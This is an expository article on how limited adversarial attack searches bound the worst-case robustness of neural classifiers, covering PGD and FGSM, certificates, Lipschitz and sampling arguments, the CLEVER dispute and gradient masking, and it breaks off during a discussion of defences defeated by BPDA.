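# When Limited Attack Searches Give Sound Bounds on the Worst-Case Robustness of Neural Classifiers

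## What does a worst-case robustness figure claim?

The worst-case robustness of a classifier measures how often it is still correct when an adversary may alter its inputs within stated limits. A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "3" for a scanned digit or "panda" for a photograph. Given an input $x$, the neural networks discussed here compute a score $f_i(x)$ for every label $i$ and output the label with the highest score, written $f(x)$. Ordinary accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly when nobody interferes. A robustness figure, such as "46% under attack", looks similar, but it also depends on which alterations the adversary was allowed to make and, as people tend to forget, on how thoroughly someone searched for the most damaging ones.

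### Adversarial examples and allowed sets

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that such inputs are easy to make. Shifting each pixel value of a photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store, changed the image classifier GoogLeNet's label from "panda" to "gibbon". *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture. With changes of up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a simple classifier went wrong on 99.9% of the test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Those classifiers are now outdated, but the set-up is still in use. For example, *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) works with the worst loss over all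 inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original.

How close a classifier comes to an error shows in its margin, the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label:

$$m(x,y) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x).$$

If "panda" scores 4.1 and "gibbon" comes next with 3.8, the margin is 0.3. An adversary tries to push the margin below zero, which would make the prediction wrong.

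"Slightly" also needs a measure, and researchers mostly use one of two distances. The $\ell_\infty$ distance between two images is the largest change in any single pixel. The $\ell_2$ distance is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A change can be small under one distance and large under the other. In a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.1 and an $\ell_2$ distance of 2.8. Changing one pixel from 0 to 0.9 gives 0.9 on both. An adversary with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.1 may therefore make only the first change, and one with an $\ell_2$ limit of 1 may make only the second.

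The allowed set $S(x)$ contains every input that the adversary may substitute for $x$. It is usually a ball, meaning all images within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. In *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) describe the $\ell_\infty$ limit as a common proxy for "imperceptible", which they find hard to define formally.

A threat model specifies the attacker's knowledge, resources and goal as well as the allowed set. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) separates untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label, from targeted ones, which must produce a particular label. The figures below all concern untargeted attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that a threat model is needed even when security is not the concern, because without one a robustness claim is either impossible or trivially easy to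 refute. NIST, the US standards institute, covers attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge in its taxonomy of March 2025, according to the OECD's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), an entry in a register of AI policies.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly no matter which member of $S(x)$ the attacker picks, so an input counts as an error if even one member is misclassified. Nobody can check this by enumeration. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.1 and 8-bit pixels, each pixel of a 784-pixel digit image can take up to 51 values, so the allowed set around a single image can hold up to $51^{784}$ images, a number with more than 1,300 digits.

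### The one-step attack and projected gradient descent

An attacker who cannot try every possible change to an image needs a way to choose which direction to change it in. Suppose a score were a weighted sum of the pixels, $w \cdot x$. Changing the image by $\eta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \eta$. If no entry of $\eta$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in size, the attacker does best by moving every pixel by $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With $n$ pixels and weights of average magnitude $m$, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$. For 1,000 pixels, an average magnitude of 0.1 and a limit of 0.01, the score moves by 1, although no pixel moves by more than 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues considered this accumulation of small changes the main reason adversarial examples exist.

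A neural network is not a weighted sum, but one can treat it as if it were in the neighbourhood of $x$. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does just that. Let $L(x,y)$ be the loss used in training, a smooth quantity that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. Its gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises when that pixel gets brighter. FGSM takes one full-length step:

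$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

For logistic regression, where the score is a weighted sum, the step is the best possible attack inside the $\ell_\infty$ ball. It raised the error of one such model, which told 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99% at $\epsilon = 0.25$. For a deep network the step is a guess, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method's designers aimed for speed rather than the best attack.

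Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single long step with many short ones and measures the gradient afresh each time. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, with the allowed set written as $S(x)$, the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\big)\Big),$$

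where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_{S(x)}$ is the projection, which sends a point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside. (The name speaks of descent because the method descends on the negative of the loss.) For an $\ell_\infty$ ball the projection is mere clipping. If a pixel starts at 100 on the 0 to 255 scale and the limit is 8, it may range from 92 to 108; four upward steps of size 2 bring it to 108, and a fifth leaves it there. The attacker usually starts from a random point in the ball and repeats the run from several such points, because each run climbs to a local peak of the loss and the peaks differ.

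Both methods optimize a smoother substitute for classification error, because an error is all or nothing and so has no useful gradient. The choice of substitute affects how well the attack works. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, minimize the margin, whereas Raghunathan and colleagues found that PGD worked poorly on one margin-like loss and went back to cross-entropy, the usual training loss. A bad choice can make the search less successful but cannot produce a false success, because the attacker finally runs the classifier on the altered image and checks whether the label is wrong.

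### The worst-case loss and the bounds on either side of it

An attacker strategy is a rule $a$ that takes a labelled input $(x,y)$ and returns some member of $S(x)$. FGSM is one such rule, and so is PGD with given settings. Let $A$ be the set of all of them. The worst-case loss of a classifier $f$ is

$$R(f;A) = \sup_{a \in A} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(a(x,y)) \neq y\}\big].$$

The bracket is 1 when the classifier errs on the substituted input and 0 otherwise. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the inputs, and the supremum is the smallest number that no strategy's average exceeds.

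Mądry and colleagues express the same idea in a different order, taking the worst loss for each input separately and then averaging. The two versions should agree, because an attacker's choice for one image doesn't limit his choice for the next, so the best strategy is to choose the most damaging substitute for every image. Proving this rigorously takes some care with infinite sets. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove the equality for two-class problems under mild conditions on the region where the classifier outputs each label, and show that some strategy attains the supremum. They prove a similar result for general losses under a continuity condition, this time including strategies that pick the substitute at random. Randomness doesn't help an attacker against a fixed classifier, because the average loss over several substitutes is never higher than the loss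 on the most damaging one. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) still uses the strategy formulation, obtaining its worst-case distribution by applying a map to the data.

Now suppose an evaluation searches only a restricted strategy set $A'$, a part of $A$. Each strategy in $A'$ is also a strategy in $A$, so its average error is at most $R(f;A)$. That holds for every member of $A'$, hence also for their supremum. The same step works for any larger set $A''$ that contains $A$, and so

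$$R(f;A') \;\le\; R(f;A) \;\le\; R(f;A'').$$

The argument does not depend on any property of neural networks, on convexity, or on the search being competent. It also does not show how large the gaps are.

An attack gives the left-hand side, and a certificate gives the right-hand side by proving, possibly at a stated confidence level, that no member of $S(x)$ changes the prediction. Many certificates assume an attacker stronger than any real one, for instance one who can choose outputs that no input in $S(x)$ can produce, and show that even this attacker cannot change the prediction.

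Robust accuracy is one minus the worst-case loss, and subtracting from one turns the inequalities around:

$$1 - R(f;A'') \;\le\; 1 - R(f;A) \;\le\; 1 - R(f;A').$$

So accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The literature is confusing because papers bound different quantities. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) defines robustness at a point as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so any adversarial example that a search finds gives an upper bound on that distance. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) accordingly describes attacks as giving upper bounds on robustness and certificates as giving lower bounds.

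| Quantity | An attack gives | A certificate gives |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case loss | a lower bound | an upper bound |
| Robust accuracy | an upper bound | a lower bound |
| Distance to the nearest adversarial example | an upper bound | a lower bound |

A limited attack search biases attacked accuracy upward, as Uesato and colleagues stress. Adding test images reduces the random error in ordinary test accuracy, but it does not remove this bias. A search that misses adversarial examples on 100 images will keep missing them on 100,000, and the extra images will make the inflated figure look more precise. Uesato and colleagues define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the true worst-case loss and the loss that the attack achieves.

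### A hundred images

In a hypothetical test, a classifier gets 20 of 100 unmodified images wrong. An attack finds adversarial examples for 30 of the remaining 80. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property of a network holds for every input in a region, or else to find a counterexample. Here it proves that another 35 images are safe.

The 20 and the 30 are certainly not robust, so robust accuracy is at most 50%. The 35 are certainly safe, so it is at least 35%. The exact figure depends on how many of the other 15 images are safe, since the attack failed on them and the verifier reached no answer. The evidence gives no reason to favour the middle of the range. Equivalently, worst-case loss is between 50% and 65%.

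The 35 must come from the 80 images the classifier labels correctly, because a proof that the label never changes does not count if the label is wrong. The 30 and the 35 also cannot overlap, so if an image appears on both lists, one of the two programs has a bug.

For a digit classifier with one hidden layer at $\epsilon = 0.1$, Raghunathan and colleagues reported 15% error under PGD and a proof that no attack could cause more than 35% error, which puts robust accuracy between 65% and 85%. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, then ran a slower and more exact verifier on what appears to be the same network, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. They put the error between 14.36% and 30.81%. The gap of 16.45 percentage points corresponds to 1,645 undecided images out of 10,000 in the test set. Tjeng and colleagues mention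 that the older verifier had certified 372 images on which theirs ran out of time. Combining the two sets of proofs would lower the upper bound on the error to about 27.1% and leave 1,273 images undecided.

Sometimes the undecided group is empty. For a different digit classifier at the same $\epsilon$, PGD had given a lower bound of 4.11% on the robust error, and an earlier certificate had given an upper bound of 5.82%. Tjeng and colleagues found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and certified the rest, so the classifier's robust accuracy on that test set is exactly 95.62%.

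### Three ways to restrict an attacker

"Limited attack" can mean a limit on the inputs allowed, on the search method, or on the attacker's knowledge and budget. Each kind of limit affects the resulting figure differently.

Robust accuracy depends on which inputs the attacker is allowed. A verifier may determine a classifier's robust accuracy exactly at $\epsilon = 0.1$, but at $\epsilon = 0.3$ the attacker has all the same options and many more, so robust accuracy there can only be the same or lower. Small differences in the definition also matter. In the one-hidden-layer example above, Raghunathan and colleagues define a ball with no separate limits on pixel values, while Tjeng and colleagues admit only images whose pixels stay between 0 and 1. That may partly explain why PGD showed 15% error in the earlier evaluation and 11.51% in the later one, though the two runs may also have used different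 settings. Proofs of robustness without the pixel limits still hold with them, because the limits only remove images from the set.

Limiting the search method does not change which attacks the figure should cover, but it makes the result one-sided. FGSM tests a single corner of the $\ell_\infty$ ball, and PGD tests only the end points of its gradient ascent runs. Bastani and colleagues search only the region around $x$ where the network is linear. A linear program does this efficiently, but it misses any adversarial example outside that region. In each case, the attacker whom the figure is supposed to describe can still use the rest of $S(x)$, so when a search finds nothing, the classifier may be robust or the search may have been poor.

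A limit on the attacker's knowledge or budget can be part of the threat model or just a limit on the search. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists the usual grades of knowledge, from white-box, where the attacker has full access to the model and its defences, through grey-box and black-box to no-box, where the attacker has no knowledge and no direct access. Budget covers computing time, the number of restarts and, for an attacker without the model, the number of queries. If the threat model declares such a limit, the figure concerns a weaker attacker and may be correct for that attacker. If the limit only reflects what the evaluators happened to know or the resources they had, it is one more limit on the search. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) considers two equally robust defences, one where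 generating an adversarial example takes one second and another where it takes ten, and concludes that the extra time does not make the second defence more robust.

The value of $R(f;A)$ does not depend on what an attacker knows, because $A$ contains every rule that stays within $S(x)$, whether or not anyone could discover it. Knowledge does affect how well an attacker performs, as shown by the figures that Mądry and colleagues gave in 2017 for their classifier of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Its accuracy was 46% against attackers who had the network and more than 64% against transfer attacks, which use adversarial examples made on another model. The classifier and the allowed set were the same both times, so the higher figure adds no information about the worst case beyond the lower one. Even for an attacker who lacks the network, the higher figure is an upper bound,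 since the evaluation covered only some of the transfer attacks he might try.

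## When does a limited attack search prove robustness?

A failed attack does not by itself show that a classifier is robust. To prove robustness from a failed search, the evaluator needs a further fact about the search or the classifier, and such facts are often unavailable.

### When the search contains a best response

A best response to a fixed classifier is a strategy that does as much damage as any in the full set $A$. If the restricted set $A'$ contains one, the inequality $R(f;A') \le R(f;A)$ becomes an equality, and the search measures the worst-case loss exactly, even if $A'$ contains nothing else.

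For a linear classifier one can prove which strategy this is. Take two labels, so that the margin is $m(x) = w \cdot x + b$, and let the attacker change each coordinate by at most $\epsilon$. A change $\eta$ alters the margin by $w \cdot \eta$, and

$$w \cdot \eta \;=\; \sum_i w_i \eta_i \;\ge\; -\sum_i |w_i|\,|\eta_i| \;\ge\; -\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

So no allowed change lowers the margin by more than $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. The FGSM step, $\eta_i = -\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, lowers it by exactly that much. If this attack fails, no other allowed change can succeed.

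Now let the weights be $(2, -1, 3)$, the margin 1.5 and the limit $\epsilon = 0.3$. The absolute weights add up to 6, so the full attacker removes 1.8 and succeeds, leaving a margin of $-0.3$. An attacker who may change only one coordinate will choose the third and remove 0.9, leaving a margin of 0.6, so the model looks safe. An attacker who may change two removes 1.5 and gets a tie. The classifier is robust only up to $\epsilon = 0.25$, but the single-coordinate search would put the limit at 0.5. With 784 weights of equal size, a single-coordinate search would overstate the limit by a factor of 784.

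Even for a linear model, FGSM can miss the worst-case perturbation when there are more than two labels. The attacker should compute the best step against each rival label separately and keep the most damaging one, but FGSM on the usual training loss follows a mixture of the rivals' weights. Suppose the correct label's weights are zero and two rivals with equal scores have weights $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,2)$. The mixture points along $(1,1)$, so FGSM takes the step $(\epsilon,\epsilon)$, which raises each rival's score by only $\epsilon$. The step $(\epsilon,-\epsilon)$ would raise the first rival's score by $3\epsilon$.

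Deep networks have no such formula. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a ten-year review of one family of certified networks, cites a proof by Katz and colleagues that complete verification of ReLU networks, the most common kind, is NP-complete. A fast attack that found an adversarial example whenever one existed would also decide whether one exists, which most computer scientists believe no fast method can do for all ReLU networks. An attack may still be a best response to a particular network, but someone has to prove this for that network, and the proof would itself be a certificate.

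### Testing enough points when the margin cannot change fast

An evaluator who doesn't know the worst point can still test points all over the allowed set, provided the margin cannot plunge between them. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ on $S(x)$ if, for any two points $u$ and $v$ in that set,

$$|m(u) - m(v)| \le L\,\|u - v\|.$$

It never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance. Let $z_1, \dots, z_N$ be the tested points and let $r$ be their covering radius, meaning that every member of $S(x)$ lies within $r$ of at least one of them. Take any untested input $u$ and let $z_i$ be a tested point within $r$ of it. Then

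$$m(u) \;\ge\; m(z_i) - L\,\|u - z_i\| \;\ge\; m(z_i) - L r.$$

If the smallest tested margin is above $Lr$, the right-hand side is positive for every $u$, so no adversarial example exists. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) proves such a result for a grid of tested inputs. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) shows that grid search finds the true minimum to within an error that depends on the Lipschitz constant.

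If the search tests only the original image, the covering radius is $\epsilon$ and the condition becomes $m(x) > L\epsilon$, so any radius below the margin divided by $L$ is safe. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) treats this margin-based radius as the basic guarantee for Lipschitz certificates.

Testing extra points helps when the known value of $L$ is larger than the true constant. In the example above, the true constant for the $\ell_\infty$ distance is 6. Suppose the evaluator knows only that it is at most 12, and wants a proof at $\epsilon = 0.2$. Testing only the original image is not enough, because $12 \times 0.2 = 2.4$ exceeds the margin of 1.5. The evaluator therefore cuts the cube of allowed inputs into $5 \times 5 \times 5$ smaller cubes and tests the centre of each. This reduces the covering radius to 0.04. The smallest margin among the 125 centres is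 0.54, which exceeds $12 \times 0.04 = 0.48$, so the classifier is safe at $\epsilon = 0.2$.

Five divisions per coordinate are affordable with three coordinates. With the 784 pixels of a digit image they take $5^{784}$ tests, a number with 548 digits. Nor can a better arrangement of the points rescue the method. In $d$ dimensions, a ball of radius $r$ has $(r/\epsilon)^d$ times the volume of a ball of radius $\epsilon$, so covering the larger ball takes at least

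$$N \;\ge\; \left(\frac{\epsilon}{r}\right)^{d}$$

of the smaller ones. For $\ell_\infty$ balls a grid achieves this number whenever $\epsilon/r$ is whole. Merely halving the radius costs $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$, tests. *ModelGuard* (2021), a tool that checks observations against a Lipschitz-continuous model, starts from such a grid as the brute-force solution and abandons it because the grid becomes prohibitively large.

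The covering argument also fails if $L$ is too small. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that computing a network's smallest Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid upper bound, but this bound is often very loose, and a looser bound requires a finer covering.

Both problems shrink when the attacker controls only a few numbers. For example, if the attacker can rotate an image by up to 10 degrees either way, the allowed set is a curve, and testing 1,000 evenly spaced angles puts every allowed angle within 0.01 degrees of a tested one. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) takes advantage of this by sampling settings of the geometric change and fitting linear bounds on each pixel's value at those settings. It then uses a Lipschitz constant to shift the bounds until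 they also hold for the settings in between, and passes them to a verifier.

### Trying every member of a finite set

If the set of allowed inputs is finite and the search tries all of them, the result is exact without any assumption about the classifier. The set is also finite for digital images, but far too large to search exhaustively. Exhaustive search is more promising for text, because a threat model may let the attacker replace only a few words.

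*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) reports that testing every way of replacing up to $r$ words in a text of $n$ words, with $v$ substitutes for each, takes on the order of $(nv)^r$ runs of the classifier. A sentence of 20 words with eight substitutes each has 12,321 versions with at most two words replaced, which a computer can test quickly. If the attacker may replace every word, there are $9^{20}$ versions, about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$, and testing them at a million per second would take nearly 400,000 years. Film reviews in the IMDB collection are longer, with a median of $10^{31}$ allowed versions and a maximum of $10^{271}$ under the substitutions in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019).

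*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) points out that exhaustive search finds the strongest possible attack as well as proving safety. Where it is feasible, it can therefore serve as a benchmark for methods that need less computation. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) used it to measure how robust accuracy falls as the attacker gets more freedom. When the permitted number of duplications in a text rose from one to four, exhaustive accuracy fell by 11.4% for the least affected model and by more for the others. Because the search covered every permitted input, these drops reflect the models' vulnerability. With a partial search, some of the change could have come from the search doing better or worse on the larger set.

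Anyone can check a reported adversarial example by running the classifier on it, but a report of "none found" can be trusted only if the program tried everything it was supposed to try. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* warns that such a report may be the result of a bug.

### Random samples without a failure

Nobody can test every image in a ball, but an evaluator can test a random sample. Suppose the classifier fails on a share $p$ of the ball and the evaluator draws $n$ images from it independently and uniformly. The probability of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. For $n = 10{,}000$, this drops to 5% at $p \approx 0.0003$. So after 10,000 samples without a failure, the evaluator can state with 95% confidence that the classifier fails on less than about 0.03% of the ball.

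The statement is correct, but it isn't about the worst case. If the allowed set holds $51^{784}$ images, 0.03% of it could still be more than $10^{1335}$ adversarial examples. An attacker needs only one and doesn't search for it at random.

A linear model shows how far apart the two can be. Give each of 784 pixels a weight of $0.1$ or $-0.1$, and let the margin be 1.5 and $\epsilon = 0.1$. The absolute weights add up to 78.4, so a single FGSM step removes 7.84, more than five times the margin. Random changes mostly cancel out. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent bounded quantities, the share of the region that fails is at most

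$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1.5^2}{2\,\epsilon^2 \sum_i w_i^2}\right) \approx 6 \times 10^{-7}.$$

The evaluator's 10,000 samples would all pass with a probability above 99%, although the attacker could have won with a fifth of his budget.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared random and worst-case changes under the $\ell_2$ distance. The shortest change that alters a linear classifier's label is perpendicular to the boundary between the labels. In $d$ dimensions, a random change moves the input towards or away from the boundary by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length. Random noise must therefore be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the worst-case change to alter the label, a factor of nearly 400 for the ImageNet photographs in the paper. An attacker who picks the best change within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions needs one about $\sqrt{d/m}$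 times as large as the shortest. With 1% of the dimensions, that is only ten times as large, which may still be hard to see. In one demonstration, combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", written too faintly to notice, made a network misclassify a photograph.

Searching a small random subspace and dividing the distance found by $\sqrt{d/m}$ may give a fairly good estimate of the true robustness, but it doesn't give a sound bound. On four networks, with subspaces from the full space down to a hundredth of it, the measured ratio was on average between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one. For nonlinear networks, however, the theorem requires nearly flat boundaries between labels, and Fawzi and colleagues inspected only two-dimensional slices of the boundaries because the curvature was too hard to estimate. They also found their "shortest" changes with a heuristic attack, which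 can miss shorter ones.

Random noise is weak both as a defence and as a test, for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on images with $\epsilon$ randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples. A comparable network without such training misclassified 89.4%, and one trained on FGSM examples misclassified 17.9%. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) analyses classifiers that withstand large random changes but not small deliberate ones, and finds that the number of random samples needed to find the weakness can grow exponentially with the dimension. The paper also describes a modified setting, connected with non-zero margins between classes, in which this discrepancy disappears. Random testing can therefore sometimes be informative, but the evaluator would have to know that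 this setting applies.

Some researchers study the failing share for its own sake, under the name probabilistic robustness. The guide *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes whether the ball contains any adversarial examples from what proportion of the ball consists of them. For a camera with a noisy sensor, the proportion may be more useful. It depends on the assumed distribution of the noise, so *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) treats that distribution as unknown. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) objects that a finite sample cannot verify even the probabilistic claim with certainty. The sample can only give a probability about a probability, like the 95% confidence that the failing share is under 0.03%.

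Better sampling can measure much smaller shares. Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapt multi-level splitting, a technique for rare events. It estimates a tiny probability as a product of larger ones: the chance that the margin falls below a first threshold, then the chance that it falls below a lower one given that it has passed the first, and so on. Twenty stages with a chance of one in ten each reach $10^{-20}$, which plain sampling never could. If the method finds a violation, that is proof of vulnerability. If it finds none, Webb and colleagues claim only a statistical estimate. (Randomised smoothing also draws random samples, but it proves a worst-case statement about a different classifier, one that takes a vote over noisy copies of the input.)

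### The CLEVER score and Goodfellow's objection

If the missing quantity is $L$, one could try to estimate it by sampling. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed doing this with a score called CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness). They wanted a measure that did not depend on any particular attack and worked on large networks.

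For a differentiable margin, the Lipschitz constant $L$ over a ball is the largest size of the gradient in that ball, measured in the norm that matches the distance (for $\ell_2$, ordinary length). Weng and colleagues drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points around each image, computed the gradient at every point and kept the largest gradient norm from each batch. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, describes which distributions these maxima can follow. They fitted one with a finite upper endpoint, used that endpoint as their estimate of $L$, and divided the margin by it.

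The extrapolation is meant to correct for plain sampling, which can overstate robustness. The largest observed gradient is only a lower bound on $L$, so dividing by it can give a radius that is too large. Fitting a distribution raises the estimate of $L$, but not necessarily by enough.

In the original paper, Weng and colleagues reported cases where the CLEVER score was not a valid lower bound. A lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example cannot exceed the distance to one that an attack has found. On the ImageNet network Inception-v3, the $\ell_2$ score exceeded the distance found by Carlini and Wagner's attack for between 15% and 25% of images, depending on the target label. For two other ImageNet networks, the figure was at most 4%. On a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, when the target was the runner-up label, the attack succeeded at an average distance of 0.262,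 while the average score was 0.599. The paper presented CLEVER as an estimate of a lower bound, but a user who has only the score cannot tell for which images it is too high.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, raised the general objection that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample takes any vulnerable network and rounds each input value to one of, say, 255 levels before the network processes it. The network behaves almost as before and is just as vulnerable. But the rounding function is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient at a random point is almost surely zero, and CLEVER treats the network as constant. This is a case of gradient masking, where a model's gradients stop being useful but its adversarial examples remain. One could reply that CLEVER does not apply here, because a function with jumps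 has no Lipschitz constant. So Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep, narrow ramp. The function then has a very large Lipschitz constant, but narrowing the ramps can make the chance of sampling any of them arbitrarily small.

He added that every function on a digital computer is either constant or changes in jumps, because the machine rounds its numbers. The theory behind CLEVER therefore never strictly applies to a running program. Gradients may round to zero when a unit saturates, and the score does not indicate when this happens. Rounding also matters for proper certificates. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) presents a check that is sound for the arithmetic the network actually performs.

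In October 2018, Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is a tool for people who know how the network processes its input and can therefore compute gradients as if the staircase were not there. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with 100 images, adding either a reduction from 8-bit to 3-bit colour or JPEG compression. For the runner-up label, the average score was 0.142 without the additions, 0.102 with the reduced colour and 0.115 with JPEG, so the masking did not inflate it. They concluded that their results remedy the concerns.

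That answers the staircase example only if the evaluator has noticed the staircase. Goodfellow had already allowed that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if its user knew what was destroying the gradients and could remove it. His complaint about silent failure concerned users who don't know, and the reply excludes numerical problems with the condition "unless backpropagation fails". A substitute gradient also doesn't turn the estimate into a bound, because the theorem requires the Lipschitz constant of the function actually in use.

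Sampled gradients would give a true bound on $L$ if the samples covered the ball and one also knew how fast the gradient can change. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses both conditions in a proof. With this approach, the number of sample points again grows exponentially with the dimension.

### What PROVEN certifies

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018), a later method from an overlapping group, certifies the probability that a prediction stays the same when random noise from a stated distribution disturbs the input. This guarantee is proven, but it explicitly does not cover the worst case.

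The method starts from a verifier that has found a linear function $A \cdot x + c$ lying below the margin everywhere in the ball. For a worst-case certificate, one checks that the lowest value of this function in the ball is positive. PROVEN asks instead how likely the function is to be positive under the noise. If the noise in each pixel is independent, symmetric and at most $\epsilon$ in size, and if $\mu > 0$ is the function's value at the original image, Hoeffding's inequality gives

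$$\Pr[\text{margin} > 0] \;\ge\; 1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\,\epsilon^2 \sum_i A_i^2}\right).$$

This is the inequality from the 784-pixel example, with the verifier's linear function in place of the classifier. It involves no sampling, so the evaluator doesn't have to add a confidence level.

The probabilistic guarantee gives larger certified radii, sometimes much larger. For a small digit classifier with 20 units per layer, the worst-case radius averaged 0.027 over ten images and the radius at a probability of 99.99% averaged 0.049, an increase of 79%. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the increase was about 11%, from 0.00189 to 0.00209. The paper calls 99.99% a confidence level, by which it means that bounded random noise of that size changes the label at most once in 10,000 times. This doesn't make it nearly certain that no attack exists below 0.049. Against an attacker who chooses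 the change, the certified radius for the digit classifier still averages 0.027.

The paper's results for Gaussian noise are weaker than the formula implies, because the linear function is a valid bound only inside the ball and Gaussian noise can fall outside it. Weng and colleagues limit the noise so that about 99.7% of it stays within range. If that figure applies to each pixel separately and the pixels vary independently, all 784 pixels of a digit image stay within range together only about 12% of the time.

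## Why do attack searches miss attacks that exist?

Most attack searches use gradient ascent on a loss. Such a search can miss a nearby adversarial example if the gradient is missing or misleading, if the evaluator stops too early, or if the loss rewards the wrong outcome. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call gradient masking "obfuscated gradients" when it follows necessarily from the design of a defence. Many of the examples below come from that paper and from a similar re-evaluation two years later.

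### Steps without a useful derivative

Many defences clean up an image before classifying it, for example by rounding the pixel values or compressing the file. If $g$ is the cleaning step and $f$ the classifier, the defended system computes $f(g(x))$, and by the chain rule its gradient has the derivative of $g$ as a factor. If $g$ rounds, that factor is zero almost everywhere, as in Goodfellow's counterexample to CLEVER, so PGD never leaves its starting point.

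Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) avoids this problem. The attacker runs the real $g$ to compute the output, but uses the derivative of a similar, smooth function to compute the gradient. If $g$ roughly reproduces its input, the attacker can use the identity function, whose derivative is 1. Suppose $g$ rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth, and brightening a pixel of 0.34 would make the classifier more likely to err. The true gradient is zero because 0.34 and nearby values all round to 0.3. With the substitute derivative, the attack moves the pixel up to 0.36, and the classifier receives 0.4. These steps are less accurate than true gradient steps, so the attack often needs more of them.

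Thermometer encoding is a defence that replaces each pixel value with a string of bits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 on a ten-level scale. Buckman and colleagues combined it with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 0.031$ (about 8/255, a common limit for this dataset). Their own results gave reason to doubt this figure, because transfer attacks lowered accuracy to 67%, and an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to lower it to 30%. An adversarially trained network without the encoding kept 47%, so the encoding seems to have reduced robustness.

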